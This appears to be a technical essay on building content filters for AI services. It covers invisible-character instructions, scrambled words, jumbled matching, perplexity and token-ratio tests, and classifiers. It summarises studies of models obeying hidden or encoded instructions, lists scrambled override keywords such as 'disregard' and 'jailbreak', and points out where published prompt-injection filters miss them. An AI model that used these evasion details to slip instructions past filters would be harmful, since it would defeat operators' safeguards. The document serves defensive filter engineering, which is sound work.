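Most invisible characters have legitimate uses. Some control how neighbouring letters join, some select between versions of an emoji, and others help display text that mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew. In the middle of an English word they usually do nothing except prevent a match, so a filter can safely ignore them when it compares words.

Invisible characters can also carry text of their own. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether language models would follow instructions written entirely in these characters. He took 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a wrong answer. Each question had nine versions, one with nothing hidden and eight that combined two ways of encoding the instruction with four levels of hint, giving 270 test cases.

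The lowest hint level gave no indication that the question contained hidden text. The second identified the characters present, and the third gave the full decoding rules. The fourth kept the rules but made the hidden instruction more forceful, telling the model to ignore everything before it. Graves ran the cases on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. Graves counted a model as complying if it gave only the hidden answer.

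Averaged over all hint levels, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 16.9% across the models without the tool, and from 1.6% to 71.2% with it. The tool raised compliance because models could write a short program to decode the characters. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. The highest rates, close to 100%, required both the tool and hints.

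The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models can decode than of how often they would obey a hidden message on a web page, because the page's author usually can't give the model decoding instructions. It still exposes a problem with step 3. If the filter deletes invisible characters only from its own copy and the model receives the original, the model may read text that the filter never checked. The filter should at least record how many invisible characters it removed and where they were. One of the two encodings needed 96 of them in a row to hide a 12-character instruction, and a run like that doesn't occur in ordinary writing.

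Graves recommends removing suspicious sequences and the whole block of invisible characters called tags before the text reaches the model. He warns against deleting every zero-width character, since some scripts and emoji need them. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales also depend on tags.

### What normalisation damages

Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to stop two letters from connecting. The words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only in that character, so a filter that removes it treats them as the same word. The Unicode Consortium gives further examples from South Asia. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without its non-joiner, and removing a joiner from the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka makes the first part display incorrectly.

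The standard's rules for identifiers limit the damage by letting software keep a joining character where it affects how the surrounding letters are displayed, such as between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect, and remove it elsewhere. A content filter could use the same rules, with an exception for emoji. The extra checks should add little delay because joining characters are rare in most text.

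Folding accents merges words in languages that use accents to tell them apart. A French visitor to the cookery site who asks about peaches ("pêche") would trigger a filter that lists the word for sin ("péché"), because both become "peche". Correct case folding also depends on the language. Turkish has an "i" with a dot and one without, each with its own capital, and the city name "Diyarbakır" contains both. Unicode's default folding turns a capital "I" into a dotted "i", so the name in capitals does not match the name in lowercase.

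NFKC can change the meaning of recipes and formulas. It turns "1½ cups" into what looks like "11/2 cups", and "10⁶" into "106". The Unicode Consortium says that software must not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, partly because mathematical notation uses styled characters to distinguish meanings. Computer code is even easier to break. Decoding an escape can change what a program does, and replacing digits with letters can turn the variable name "x1" into "xl". Step 6 should at least leave free-standing numbers alone, or "3 eggs" becomes "e eggs".

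### A normalised copy or a cleaned message

Most of this damage is tolerable if the filter works on a copy and the model receives the original. An error in the copy can cause a false match or a missed one, but it cannot change the user's question. If the service sends the normalised text to the model, the errors also affect people whose messages contain nothing disallowed. A customer called Peña who asks for help with a letter might find it signed "Pena", and a programmer who asks why an escape isn't working might get an answer about code with no escape in it.

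Normalisation can turn one character into several or delete it, so the tenth character of the normalised copy may correspond to the seventh of the original. A filter that masks words needs to record where each character came from, or it will mask the wrong part of the message. A filter that only allows or blocks whole messages doesn't need this record.

Altering the model's input makes the filter and the model process the same text, which closes the gap that *Reverse CAPTCHA* exposed. This is a good reason to remove long runs of invisible characters, or to reject the message and ask the user to retype it, but not to fold accents or replace digits. The model can usually read those variants anyway, and automatic correction did not reliably help in tests by Zhu and colleagues. A sensible system would remove from the model's input only characters that have no plausible purpose where they appear,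 and make all other changes on the filter's copy.

W3C similarly distinguishes case folding, which is for comparing text, from changing case for display, and notes that folding permanently discards information. Its guidance on matching is still developing, with a new working draft released in July 2026, according to CADE's *W3C publishes draft guidance on consistent text matching across the web*.

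None of the seven steps restores the order of scrambled letters, since NFKC can reorder accents and other marks but not letters. If a visitor asks the cookery site about "mramalade", the word comes out of the last step unchanged.

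## Matching words whatever the order of their letters

Normalisation leaves "mramalade" unchanged, but the misspelling has the same letters as "marmalade", with three a's, two m's, and one each of d, e, l and r. A filter that compares letter counts instead of spellings will recognise the word with its letters in any order. The counts form a letter-count vector, which for English is a list of 26 numbers, one per letter. "Listen" and "silent" both have a 1 in the positions for e, i, l, n, s and t and a 0 everywhere else.

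### One key for every ordering

Software can turn each vector into a key (a short string or a single number) and look that up instead of comparing the vectors number by number. The table shows three forms of this letter-count signature.

| Form | Result for both "listen" and "silent" |
|---|---|
| Letter counts | e1 i1 l1 n1 s1 t1 |
| Sorted letters | eilnst |
| Sum of letter values | 95,188,285,345 |

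Sorting the letters alphabetically is the easiest method to program. The sorted string contains the same information as the letter counts, so two words produce the same string only if they contain each letter the same number of times. "Marmalade" and "mramalade" both become "aaadelmmr".

One key replaces all the spellings made by reordering a word's letters. A word of k letters has k!/(c₁! c₂! …) different orderings, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1 and each c is the number of times one letter occurs. The division avoids counting the same spelling more than once when letters repeat. "Listen" has six different letters and therefore 6! = 720 orderings, while "marmalade" has 9!/(3! × 2!) = 30,240. If the first and last letters must stay in place, only the interior letters can move, which leaves 4! = 24 orderings of "listen" and 7!/3! = 840 of "marmalade".

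The filter builds an index of keys once and then consults it for each word of a message:

```
Build the index:
    for each word in the blocklist
        word = normalise(word)
        add word to index[sort_letters(word)]

Check a message:
    for each word in normalise(message)
        key = sort_letters(word)
        if index contains key
            report the word and the entries under key
```

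The index is normally a hash table, a structure that finds an entry in about the same time however many it holds. A 100-word message therefore needs 100 lookups, whether the blocklist has ten entries or 10,000. Comparing every word with every entry would take a million comparisons with the larger list. Sorting each word's letters adds little work because words are short, and the whole check takes far less computation than running even a small classifier.

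Storing the original entries under each key lets the filter report the suspected word. It also lets the filter distinguish exact matches from rearranged ones, so an operator can block exact matches and send rearranged ones for a closer check.

To find a phrase such as "orange marmalade", the filter can look for the two words' signatures next to each other. Accidental matches are much rarer than with either word alone, because both words have to match. Using one signature for the whole phrase would also allow letters to move from one word to the other. This makes the filter more permissive but rarely helps, since few readers would recognise the result.

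On a streamed answer, the filter has to wait for the end of each word, because "marmalad" and "marmalade" have different signatures.

### Anagram hashing

Spelling correctors used keys that ignore letter order before chatbot filters existed. *Character confusion versus focus word-based correction of spelling and OCR variants* (Reynaert, 2010) describes anagram hashing, a method for correcting scanned Dutch documents in which the scanning software had misread many characters. Such a corrector has to find similar words in a vocabulary of more than a million, and comparing every pair would take far too long.

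Reynaert's key is the sum in the last row of the table above. Each character has a numerical code, such as 97 for "a" and 98 for "b". The method raises each code to the fifth power and adds the results:

Key(w) = f(c₁)⁵ + f(c₂)⁵ + … + f(cₖ)⁵

Here c₁ to cₖ are the letters of the word w, and f gives a letter's code. Addition gives the same total in any order, so all anagrams share a key. Reynaert chose the fifth power by experiment. Adding the codes without raising them to a power would give some words with different letters the same key. For example, "ad" and "bc" would both give 197.

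Different sets of letters can still have the same sum of fifth powers. For example, "afgqrw" and "bckmuv" have no letter in common, yet both have the sum 92,762,923,248. Neither is a word, and a filter can remove any such false match by comparing the sorted letters of the strings it retrieves with those of the input. Matching on sorted letters from the start avoids these collisions.

A sum is preferable because software can do arithmetic with it. If someone leaves an "a" out of "marmalade" and writes "marmlade", the keys of the two words differ by exactly 97⁵, the value of one "a". To find words with one letter replaced, the corrector subtracts the value of the old letter and adds that of the new one. In Reynaert's example, subtracting "s" from "yesterday" and adding "a" leads to the typing error "yeaterday". Words whose letters have only changed places need no arithmetic because they are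 already stored under the same key.

The key ignores the order of letters, so a lookup can return words whose letters are in a very different order. The misspelling "melonsteen", for example, shares a key with two correct Dutch words, "molensteen" (millstone) and "steenmolen" (stone mill). Reynaert's program therefore calculates the edit distance between each retrieved pair and discards the pair if the distance is too large. "Melonsteen" is only two replacements away from "molensteen", so the program links those two. Calculating the distance takes much longer than looking up a key, but the program does it only for the few candidates the lookup returns.

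Reynaert also reversed the search, so that the program took one change at a time and found every pair of words that differed by it, rather than taking one word at a time and trying every possible change to it. An alphabet of 31 symbols and a limit of two edits gave 123,752 changes to try. On parliamentary records containing about 1.16 million distinct words, this cut the running time from about 22 hours to just over three, with almost identical accuracy. When the program offered only its best suggestion, it found 92.3% of 890 known misspellings of 20 test words, and 95.6% of the links it made were correct.

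These scores do not measure how well the method handles scrambling, because only 26 of the 5,047 errors that Reynaert sampled from the records were transpositions. The rest were mainly inserted, missing or misread characters, for which the key served as a fast index to similar words. The experiment is good evidence that signature lookup, which later tools still use, works at scale. *Analiticcl*, a spelling corrector hosted by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), uses anagram hashing to keep lookups fast at larger edit distances. Proycon's *Anavec* stored the letter counts themselves in a matrix.

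A spelling corrector looks for the most likely accidental typo, so it can discard a word whose letters are far out of place. A content filter has to consider such words because it is meant to catch people who scramble them on purpose.

### Keeping the first and last letters

Most filters that look for scrambled words in AI services require the first and last letters to be correct and ignore the order of the letters between them. Sperduti and Moreo define the corresponding key as the first letter, the interior letters in alphabetical order, then the last letter. "Lsiten" and "listen" both become "leistn". "Silent" becomes "seilnt", so these filters can distinguish it from "listen".

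"Trail" and "trial" have the same fixed-ends key, but such pairs are fairly uncommon. In the British National Corpus, Sperduti and Moreo counted 1,372 words that share a fixed-ends key with another word, compared with 13,904 that share a full signature.

However, the filter misses any scrambling that moves the first or last letter. For "listen", the fixed-ends key covers only 24 of the 720 orderings. Whether the others matter depends on the model behind the filter. A small model may make little sense of them, but GPT-4o could read most fully scrambled text in tests by Yu and colleagues.

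Developers often add fixed-ends matching to defend against prompt injection, which means text that tries to make a model ignore its operator's instructions. A widely copied example is in OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The sample code first searches for suspicious phrases with regexes. It then splits the message into words and compares each with six keywords, including "ignore", "delete" and "system", using a helper function that works as follows:

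```
is_similar(word, keyword):
    if the lengths differ, or the word has under 3 letters
        return no
    return yes if
        the first letters are equal, and
        the last letters are equal, and
        the sorted interior letters are equal
```

A correctly spelt keyword passes all of these tests, because the code does not exclude exact matches. A user who asks "How do I delete a photo?" or mentions a heating system would therefore be told that the service cannot process the request. The regexes that run first match whole phrases because words like "delete" and "system" are harmless on their own, but the second check flags the single words anyway.

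Adding a condition that the word must differ from the keyword would fix this. The helper would then match only misspelt keywords and leave correctly spelt ones to the phrase search.

The helper also misses some of the misspellings that OWASP lists. OWASP gives "delte" for "delete" as an example of a scrambled word, but "delte" lacks a letter and so fails the helper's length test. The helper catches two of the cheat sheet's three test messages with misspelt words, because each contains keywords with two neighbouring letters swapped. The third contains a keyword with an extra letter, which neither the helper nor the regexes match.

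The code compares each word with the six keywords one by one, which is fast enough for such a short list. For a long blocklist, it would be better to store the fixed-ends keys in an index like the one above, so that each word needs only one lookup.

OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a deployed filter that took many of its patterns from the cheat sheet. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from various companies, and the optional filter checks them for fixed-ends variants of a list of target words. It also removes the spaces from words typed with a space between letters and scans the text again. The company recommends first running the filter in a mode that records matches without blocking anything. An operator who did this with the OWASP code would soon see many matches on the correctly spelled word "system".

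### Rewriting the message before matching

OpenIG, an open-source gateway that sits between an application and a model, has used fixed-ends matching in two ways. Open Identity Platform's *Prompt Injection Mitigation in AI Systems Using API Gateway* (2026) provides a script with seven keywords. When a word of at least four letters has the same fixed-ends key as a keyword, the script replaces the word with that keyword. Regexes then search the repaired text for suspicious phrases.

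This method avoids the worst fault of the OWASP code. A keyword alone does not trigger the filter, because the regexes must still match the rest of the phrase. One set of phrase patterns can also cover both normal and scrambled spellings, so nobody has to write a pattern for each misspelling.

The script sends the repaired text to the model, however, and some of the repairs are wrong. One of the keywords is "previous", which differs from "pervious" only in the order of its interior letters. If a builder asks how to lay pervious concrete, a paving material that lets water through, the model receives a question about "previous concrete". The script also splits each message at spaces and line breaks and rejoins it with single spaces, which runs lists together and destroys the indentation of code.

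Open Identity Platform presents the script as a proof of concept that users should adapt. The obvious adaptation is to repair a copy of the prompt, search the copy for suspicious phrases, and send the original to the model if nothing matches. The builder's question would then reach the model unchanged, and the mistaken repair could do harm only if it completed one of those phrases.

### OpenIG's distance check

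OpenIG's documentation also describes a built-in filter. According to Open Identity Platform's *Interface InjectionDetector*, a chain of detectors runs a regex search and a scrambled-word search, and can stop early. The scrambled-word search applies the fixed-ends rule and then, according to Open Identity Platform's *Class TypoglycemiaDetector*, checks the edit distance of each match to remove accidental matches between unrelated words.

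The distance is the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring letters. Open Identity Platform's *Class LLMPromptGuardFilter* gives defaults of 3 for the distance limit and 4 letters for the minimum word length.

The documentation includes several scrambled words that the filter is supposed to catch. The table applies the stated rule to eight of them, assuming the filter ignores case and has the intended word on its list.

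| Documented spelling | Intended word | Result under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| preivous | previous | Match, one edit |
| sstyem | system | Match, two edits |
| drsreigad | disregard | Match, three edits |
| Inoger | ignore | No match, ends in "r" |
| jilkbraae | jailbreak | No match, ends in "e" |
| isutrctions | instructions | No match, lacks an "n" |
| promt | prompt | No match, lacks a "p" |
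| jialbrek | jailbreak | No match, lacks an "a" |

Only three of the eight words satisfy the rule, and one of those is exactly at the distance limit. The other five fail the fixed-ends test, so raising the limit would not help. The running code may be more lenient than its documentation, but an operator should test it on these words before assuming so.

The documentation's example of an accidental match is also wrong. It gives "satin" and "saint" as words that share a key but that the distance check separates. They end in different letters, so their keys differ and they never reach the distance check. The check wouldn't separate them anyway, because moving the "t" takes two edits and the limit is 3.

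"Trail" and "trial" do share a key, and they are one swap apart, just as "lsiten" and "listen" are. No distance limit can accept "lsiten" for "listen" but reject "trial" for "trail", because the distance measures how far the letters have moved, not whether the result is a real word. At its default setting, the check passes every fixed-ends match for words of five letters or fewer, because rearranging their interior letters never takes more than two edits.

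Six-letter words are hardly different. Of the 24 arrangements of "listen" that keep its first and last letters in place, only three are more than three edits from the original. One is "lteisn", which swaps the pairs "is" and "te".

The distance check starts to reject more matches with longer words, and these are the wrong ones to reject. Reversing the interior of "marmalade" gives "mdalamrae", which has the correct letters and ends but is more than three edits away, so the check rejects it while accepting "trail". A nine-letter string with the same letters and ends as a listed word is very unlikely to occur by accident, which makes it the strongest evidence the method can offer.

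A dictionary would separate these cases better, because it contains "trail" but not "lsiten" or "mdalamrae". The filter can then ignore any match where the typed word is in the dictionary, although it will miss someone who deliberately writes "trail" for "trial". Edit distance could still be useful as a score, since a model is more likely to interpret a lightly scrambled word correctly, but the filter should not use it to decide whether a match counts.

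JohnLinotte's small Python package *prompt-injection-sanitizer* reverses the arrangement. It looks for words within a certain edit distance of a keyword, then checks letter counts to avoid flagging real words. This check cannot always require identical letters, because the package's own examples of words it catches include "instrctions", which lacks a "u".

### Missing, extra and ambiguous letters

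Five of the misspellings in the last few paragraphs, counting "delte", are missing a letter. Exact signature matching treats a word with a missing letter as a different word, so a filter meant to catch these misspellings must tolerate small differences between signatures.

The natural measure is the difference between two letter-count vectors. The filter first cancels every letter that the two words share. It then counts what is left on each side and takes the larger number. "Delte" and "delete" leave nothing on one side and an "e" on the other, so their difference is 1. "Plum" and "slum" leave a "p" and an "s", which also gives 1, because a single replacement would account for both. In symbols, for words with counts pᵢ and qᵢ, the difference is

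D = max(Σ max(pᵢ − qᵢ, 0), Σ max(qᵢ − pᵢ, 0)).

D can never exceed the edit distance, because a single edit reduces D by at most 1. Swapping two letters changes no counts, inserting or deleting a letter changes one count by 1, and replacing a letter lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1.

The difference is therefore a quick way to rule words out. If a corrector is limited to words within two edits, it can discard any pair with a difference of 3 without calculating the edit distance. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a small edit distance. "Listen" and "silent" have a difference of 0 but are four edits apart, so Reynaert still had to check the edit distance of the remaining pairs.

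A filter meant to ignore letter order can skip that second check and match any word whose difference from a listed word is at most 1. Without the fixed-ends condition, this rule would catch all eight of OpenIG's documented spellings, because five have a difference of 0 from the intended word and three have a difference of 1.

To do this quickly, the filter can alter the key of each word in the message, or the operator can store altered keys for each blocklist entry in advance. A word with six different letters, such as "listen" or "marmalade", has 183 keys: the original, 6 with one letter removed, 26 with one added and 150 with one replaced. If the operator stores them, a blocklist of 10,000 such words would need roughly two million keys, a modest amount of memory, and checking a message would still take one lookup per word.

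The tolerance is a far bigger problem for accuracy than for memory. Allowing a difference of 1 matches "plum" with "slum", "lamp", "pulp" and "plus" as well as its anagram "lump". Long words have fewer neighbours, so a filter can reasonably allow one wrong letter in "marmalade" and none in "plum". Reynaert left out words of five letters or fewer in one version of the program, on the grounds that short words resemble too many others and produce more false positives.

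Letter counts can also help with the ambiguous digits that normalisation leaves behind. Position-by-position comparison can recognise "l1sten", but not a scrambled version such as "ls1ten". To match the scrambled version, the filter can remove its unambiguous letters, l, s, t, e and n, from "listen". This leaves an "i", which is one of the letters that "1" can stand for, so the word matches.

This avoids generating a separate spelling for every reading of every digit. When a word contains several symbols, the filter has to check that it can match each one to a different leftover letter, but so few letters are left that the check is simple.

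### When the spaces are unreliable

The methods described so far work only if the filter can identify where words begin and end. A writer can run words together, and the normalisation step that rejoins separated letters can do the same by mistake. The filter then has to search for the letters of a blocked word anywhere in a continuous string.

Computer scientists call this jumbled pattern matching, and they call the letter-count vector a Parikh vector. In *Algorithms for Jumbled Pattern Matching in Strings*, Burcsi, Cicalese and colleagues (2011) define a match as any stretch of the text with the same vector as the pattern. *On Hardness of Jumbled Indexing* (2014) mentions applications in biology, such as comparing protein sequences.

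The standard method slides a window of the pattern's length along the text. When the window moves one place, one letter leaves and one enters, so the program updates two letter counts and keeps the rest. For example, if the cookery site blocks "plum" and receives "mypulmjam", the window is four letters long.

| Window | Letter out | Letter in | Missing from "plum" | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mypu | | | l | y |
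| ypul | m | l | m | y |
| **pulm** | y | m | none | none |
| ulmj | p | j | p | j |
| lmja | u | a | p, u | j, a |
| mjam | l | m | p, u, l | m, j, a |

The third window contains exactly the right letters, so the filter reports a match. The filter can avoid comparing all 26 counts at each step by keeping a running total of how many letters have the wrong count. It adjusts the total whenever one of the two changing counts becomes right or wrong, and a total of zero means a match.

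Each step takes a fixed amount of work, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. *On Hardness of Jumbled Indexing* points out that searching for an exact string in linear time requires more complex techniques, even though it seems the easier problem. A search that ignores order needs to keep only the letter counts for each window.

Sliding a separate window through the text for each of the many words on a blocklist would be slow. With Reynaert's sum, the filter can use one window for each word length instead. Each time the window moves, the filter subtracts the value of the letter that leaves, adds the value of the letter that enters, and looks up the total in an index of all blocked words of that length. If the blocked words are 4 to 15 letters long, the filter goes through the text 12 times, however many words are on the list.

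Burcsi and colleagues also found a faster search for cases where the program can prepare the text in advance. The preparation takes linear time, and the expected time for each search then grows more slowly than the length of the text. *On Hardness of Jumbled Indexing* examines how hard it is to build an index for such searches.

Preparing the text in advance helps someone who searches the same archive repeatedly, for instance to see how often a proposed blocklist entry would have matched last month's messages. A filter that reads each message once gains nothing, since the preparation alone takes as long as sliding the window. The speed advantage of the method by Burcsi and colleagues also grows with the length of the pattern, so it is smaller for blocked words, which are short.

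The main difficulty with windows is the number of accidental matches. If the site blocks "lemon" and the filter deletes the spaces from "some long spoons", the result contains "melon", which has the same letters as "lemon", even though the customer mentioned neither fruit. A window can start in the middle of one word and end in the middle of another, so a message has many more windows than words, and each one can produce a false match.

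A filter can require a window to start and end where words do. It then still finds a scrambled and split word, such as "mra mal ade", and lets "some long" through, but it misses "mypulmjam", where the blocked word has no spaces around it. The operator could allow windows to start and end anywhere only inside long strings that are not ordinary words, since "mypulmjam" is suspicious and "some long spoons" is not. The operator should still exclude short entries, because four letters in any order turn up by chance much more often than nine.

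## Detecting disguised text statistically and with trained classifiers

Permutation-invariant matching finds only listed words, so it can miss a message about a blocked subject that avoids those words or disguises them in a way nobody anticipated. Operators therefore also use methods that need no list. Some estimate whether a text looks disguised without working out its meaning, while others try to recover or judge the meaning. Neither kind can replace the other, because customers of a puzzle site often send allowed content in scrambled form, and a disallowed request can be written in perfect English.

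### How predictable the text is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the tokens in order and gives each one a probability based on those before it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Normal English has fairly low perplexity, while scrambled or encoded text usually has high perplexity because the tokenizer splits it into fragments that seldom follow each other.

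A perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Maskey, Dras and Naseem tested such a filter on encrypted messages in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025). They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and set the threshold at the highest value they observed for legitimate decryption requests. This rule produces no false flags on the requests used to set it, but a single request with very high perplexity can raise the threshold for all text the filter checks.

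The researchers asked GPT-4o to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions, then counted how often it recovered the exact original. A low recovery rate with the filter on means the filter blocked most of the messages.

| Encoding | Harmless, no filter | Harmless, filter | Harmful, no filter | Harmful, filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each letter shifted three places | 90% | 10% | 76% | 6% |
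| Morse code | 86% | 90% | 86% | 86% |

The filter stopped nearly all of the shifted text, harmful or not, as expected, because perplexity does not measure harm. It had no effect on Morse code, probably because Morse repeats a few symbols that a language model soon learns to predict. Text can evidently have low perplexity even when a person cannot read it. Undisguised text, such as a list of part numbers or a verse in dialect, may also have high perplexity.

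### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposed dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flagging the text if the result is too low. This test doesn't need a language model.

The test works because tokenisers use fewer tokens for common words than for unusual letter sequences of the same length. The usual method of building a tokeniser, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in a large collection of text. After many thousands of merges, common words are single tokens. Unusual letter sequences occur too rarely to be merged, so the tokeniser splits them into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, the same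 passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

To set the threshold, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They made five disguised copies of each prompt: one reversed, one letter-shifted, one with digits in place of some letters, one encoded in binary and one in Base64. They then chose the value that best separated the originals from all the copies, which was 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3's tokeniser, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's.

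Accuracy over the whole collection was between 99.7% and 99.9%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers appear to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds. The collection also differed greatly from real traffic, because five-sixths of it was disguised.

The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. When the researchers compared normal prompts with one kind of disguised copy at a time, the test using GPT-4o's tokeniser was 99.6% accurate for four of the five kinds. Such different disguises are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so the errors were probably normal prompts that the test flagged each time. Normal prompts made up half of each comparison, so a 0.4% overall error rate would mean that the test flagged about 0.8% of them. The same reasoning gives about 0.4% for Llama's tokeniser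 and 1.2% for Gemma's.

Suppose 1,000 messages in a million are entirely disguised and the test catches them all. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, it would also flag 7,992 undisguised messages, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Many of the disguised messages would be harmless too. The test is therefore better suited to selecting messages for closer review than to blocking them.

Chinese and Arabic text also averages few characters per token, so the basic test misclassifies it as disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also run GPT-2's tokeniser, which breaks characters from such scripts into several meaningless pieces. Together, the decoded pieces are longer than the original text, and a filter can use this difference to recognise the script and exempt the message. They did not test disguised text in those languages, so an exempted message needs some other check.

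They did not test scrambled words either. The closest case is reversed text, which also changes only the order of the characters, and it had the lowest accuracy with every tokeniser. Fixed-ends scrambling is probably harder to detect because it leaves short words and the first and last letters of longer ones intact. In Yu and colleagues' tests, such scrambling increased the number of tokens by 46.5%. The same increase would reduce an average of 4.8 characters per token to about 3.3, which is still above all four thresholds. This estimate is rough because tokenisers differ, but it suggests that a message could pass with all its longer words scrambled.

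### One disguised word in a long message

Both measures are averages, so a single disguised word has little effect on a long message. A message of 600 characters and 125 tokens averages 4.80 characters per token. If someone scrambles "marmalade" in it and the word takes five tokens instead of two, the average falls to 600/128, or 4.69. To bring the message below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, the writer would have to add 81 tokens, which means disguising 27 words at three extra tokens each.

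Perplexity changes more, but not enough to be useful. If the original message has a perplexity of 30 and each of the five new fragments has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole message rises to about 38. Ordinary messages differ by more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch this one would also flag many of them.

The remedy is to test the message in short stretches. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their measure works on texts as short as about three tokens, and they demonstrated it with a sliding window of five tokens. A window covering only " mramalade", with its leading space, has ten characters in five tokens, an average of 2.0 characters per token, so the filter would flag it.

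Small windows also flag normal text. "Is it up to me?" has six tokens of 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1 characters. Its two five-token windows average 2.8 and 2.6 characters per token, both below GPT-4o's threshold. A 125-token message has 121 windows, and a run of short words in any of them could trigger the filter. An operator who uses windows needs to set a new threshold for them and measure false positives per message. Ignoring windows that contain only dictionary words would remove cases like this one but would require another lookup.

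### Recovering the intended word

A system that works out which word the writer meant can pass the corrected text to an ordinary blocklist or classifier. Researchers built such systems well before chat models became common. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) describes one that ignores the order of a word's inner letters.

Their model represents each word by three lists of numbers, which mark the first letter, count the letters in between, and mark the last letter. For "marmalade", these are m, then three a's and one each of d, l, m and r, then e. This is the fixed-ends key from the previous section in numerical form, so "mramalade" produces the same three lists. A recurrent neural network then reads the words in order and predicts each correct spelling from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It retains some information about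 earlier words, so it can in principle choose between "trail" and "trial", which a key alone cannot do.

The choice to keep each word's first and last letters fixed came from research on human reading. In an eye-tracking experiment by Rayner and colleagues (2006), people looked at each word for an average of 236 milliseconds in normal text, 244 when the inner letters were jumbled and 259 when the beginning letters were jumbled.

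Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the network on a standard collection of English sentences, then tested it on other sentences in which nearly every word of four or more letters had an error. The table shows the share of words each system corrected.

| System | Inner letters jumbled | One letter missing | One letter added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semi-character model | 99.0% | 85.7% | 96.7% |
| Enchant, a spellchecker | 57.2% | 37.0% | 88.5% |
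| Network that reads letters in order | 17.2% | 21.3% | 35.0% |

Missing letters were the hardest to handle because they can leave a different word, as when "place" loses its "l" and becomes "pace". The errors never affected the first or last letter, so the results don't apply to words in which those letters have moved. The model is tiny by current standards, and a version that took up about 2 megabytes still corrected 98.5% of jumbled words.

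The model's fixed vocabulary is a problem for a content filter. The model maps every input to one of its 10,000 words, so it would never recover a blocked product name outside that list and could turn an unfamiliar surname into a blocked word. An operator would have to add the blocked words to the vocabulary, retrain the model, and check each correction against the letters the user typed.

Robust encodings, which Jones, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2020, group words that typing errors could turn into one another and give each group a code. A classifier then trains on the codes instead of the words, so the method doesn't have to choose which word a misspelling stands for. If a misspelling falls into the same group as the original word, the classifier receives the same input and must give the same answer. Larger groups absorb more misspellings but merge more words with different meanings.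 Sperduti and Moreo's sorted-letter training text involves the same compromise.

### Decoding before classifying

A modern language model can recover the original text without being specially designed for it, and it can also handle disguises that don't involve letter order. The operator asks the model to rewrite a message in plain spelling, then runs a classifier on the result.

Maskey and colleagues did not test this arrangement directly, but they ran the same classifier, Llama Guard, before and after decoding. Meta built Llama Guard from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Checking only the encrypted prompt made almost no difference, as GPT-4o still decoded 73% of the harmful letter-shifted instructions exactly, compared with 76% with no filter. Llama Guard could recognise the harmful content when it checked the prompt together with GPT-4o's decoded answer. The figure then fell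 to 7%, while harmless texts still got through 91% of the time. For harmful instructions in Morse code, the figure fell from 87% to 13%.

Maskey and colleagues count some of this blocking as over-refusal, because decoding a harmful instruction is not obeying it. An operator who wants to keep certain text off the screen would call it a success. The experiment is more favourable to an output check than ordinary use, because the users had asked for the decoded text and the answers contained it. A normal answer may never repeat the disguised words, which is the reason to decode the prompt separately.

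Decoding takes more computation than classification because a model has to write out the whole message. Decoding only the messages that a statistical test has flagged would reduce the computation, but it would miss anything the test missed. The decoder can also fail. The five models in the study, all from 2024, scored no higher than 0.12 out of 1 on the harder ciphers. This is harmless if the model that answers the user can't read them either, but a decoder weaker than the answering model could let through messages that the answering model can read.

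A decoder can also make innocent text look suspicious, for instance by "correcting" the builder's "pervious concrete" to "previous concrete". As with normalisation, only the original message should go to the model that generates the response.

### Training on altered copies

A developer can train the classifier to tolerate obfuscated text instead of repairing the text first. If the training data contains "Where can I buy marmalade?" with the label "disallowed", the developer adds copies with scrambled letters, digits or hyphens and gives them the same label. Harmless examples also need altered copies that keep their original label, because otherwise the classifier may learn to treat strange spelling as a sign of a disallowed message and block people who type badly.

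Anthropic used this method on a large scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after its "constitution", a plain-language list of topics to block and similar topics to allow. A language model wrote training questions and answers for each topic. Software then translated or paraphrased them, or applied known methods of evading safeguards, sometimes several at once, while preserving the meaning.

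At a fixed false-positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more when the altered copies included more kinds of alteration. Including examples of permitted topics was just as important and improved robustness by more than 40%. The headline results combine many kinds of disguise, with no separate figure for scrambled words.

The system has two classifiers, both language models with extra training. One checks the prompt. The other checks the answer as it streams and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. In a test on 5,681 evasion attempts of kinds not in the training data, the model refused 14% without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output classifier reacted too late, and found that in 1.17% of attempts in a related test, the user would have seen harmful information before the answer stopped.

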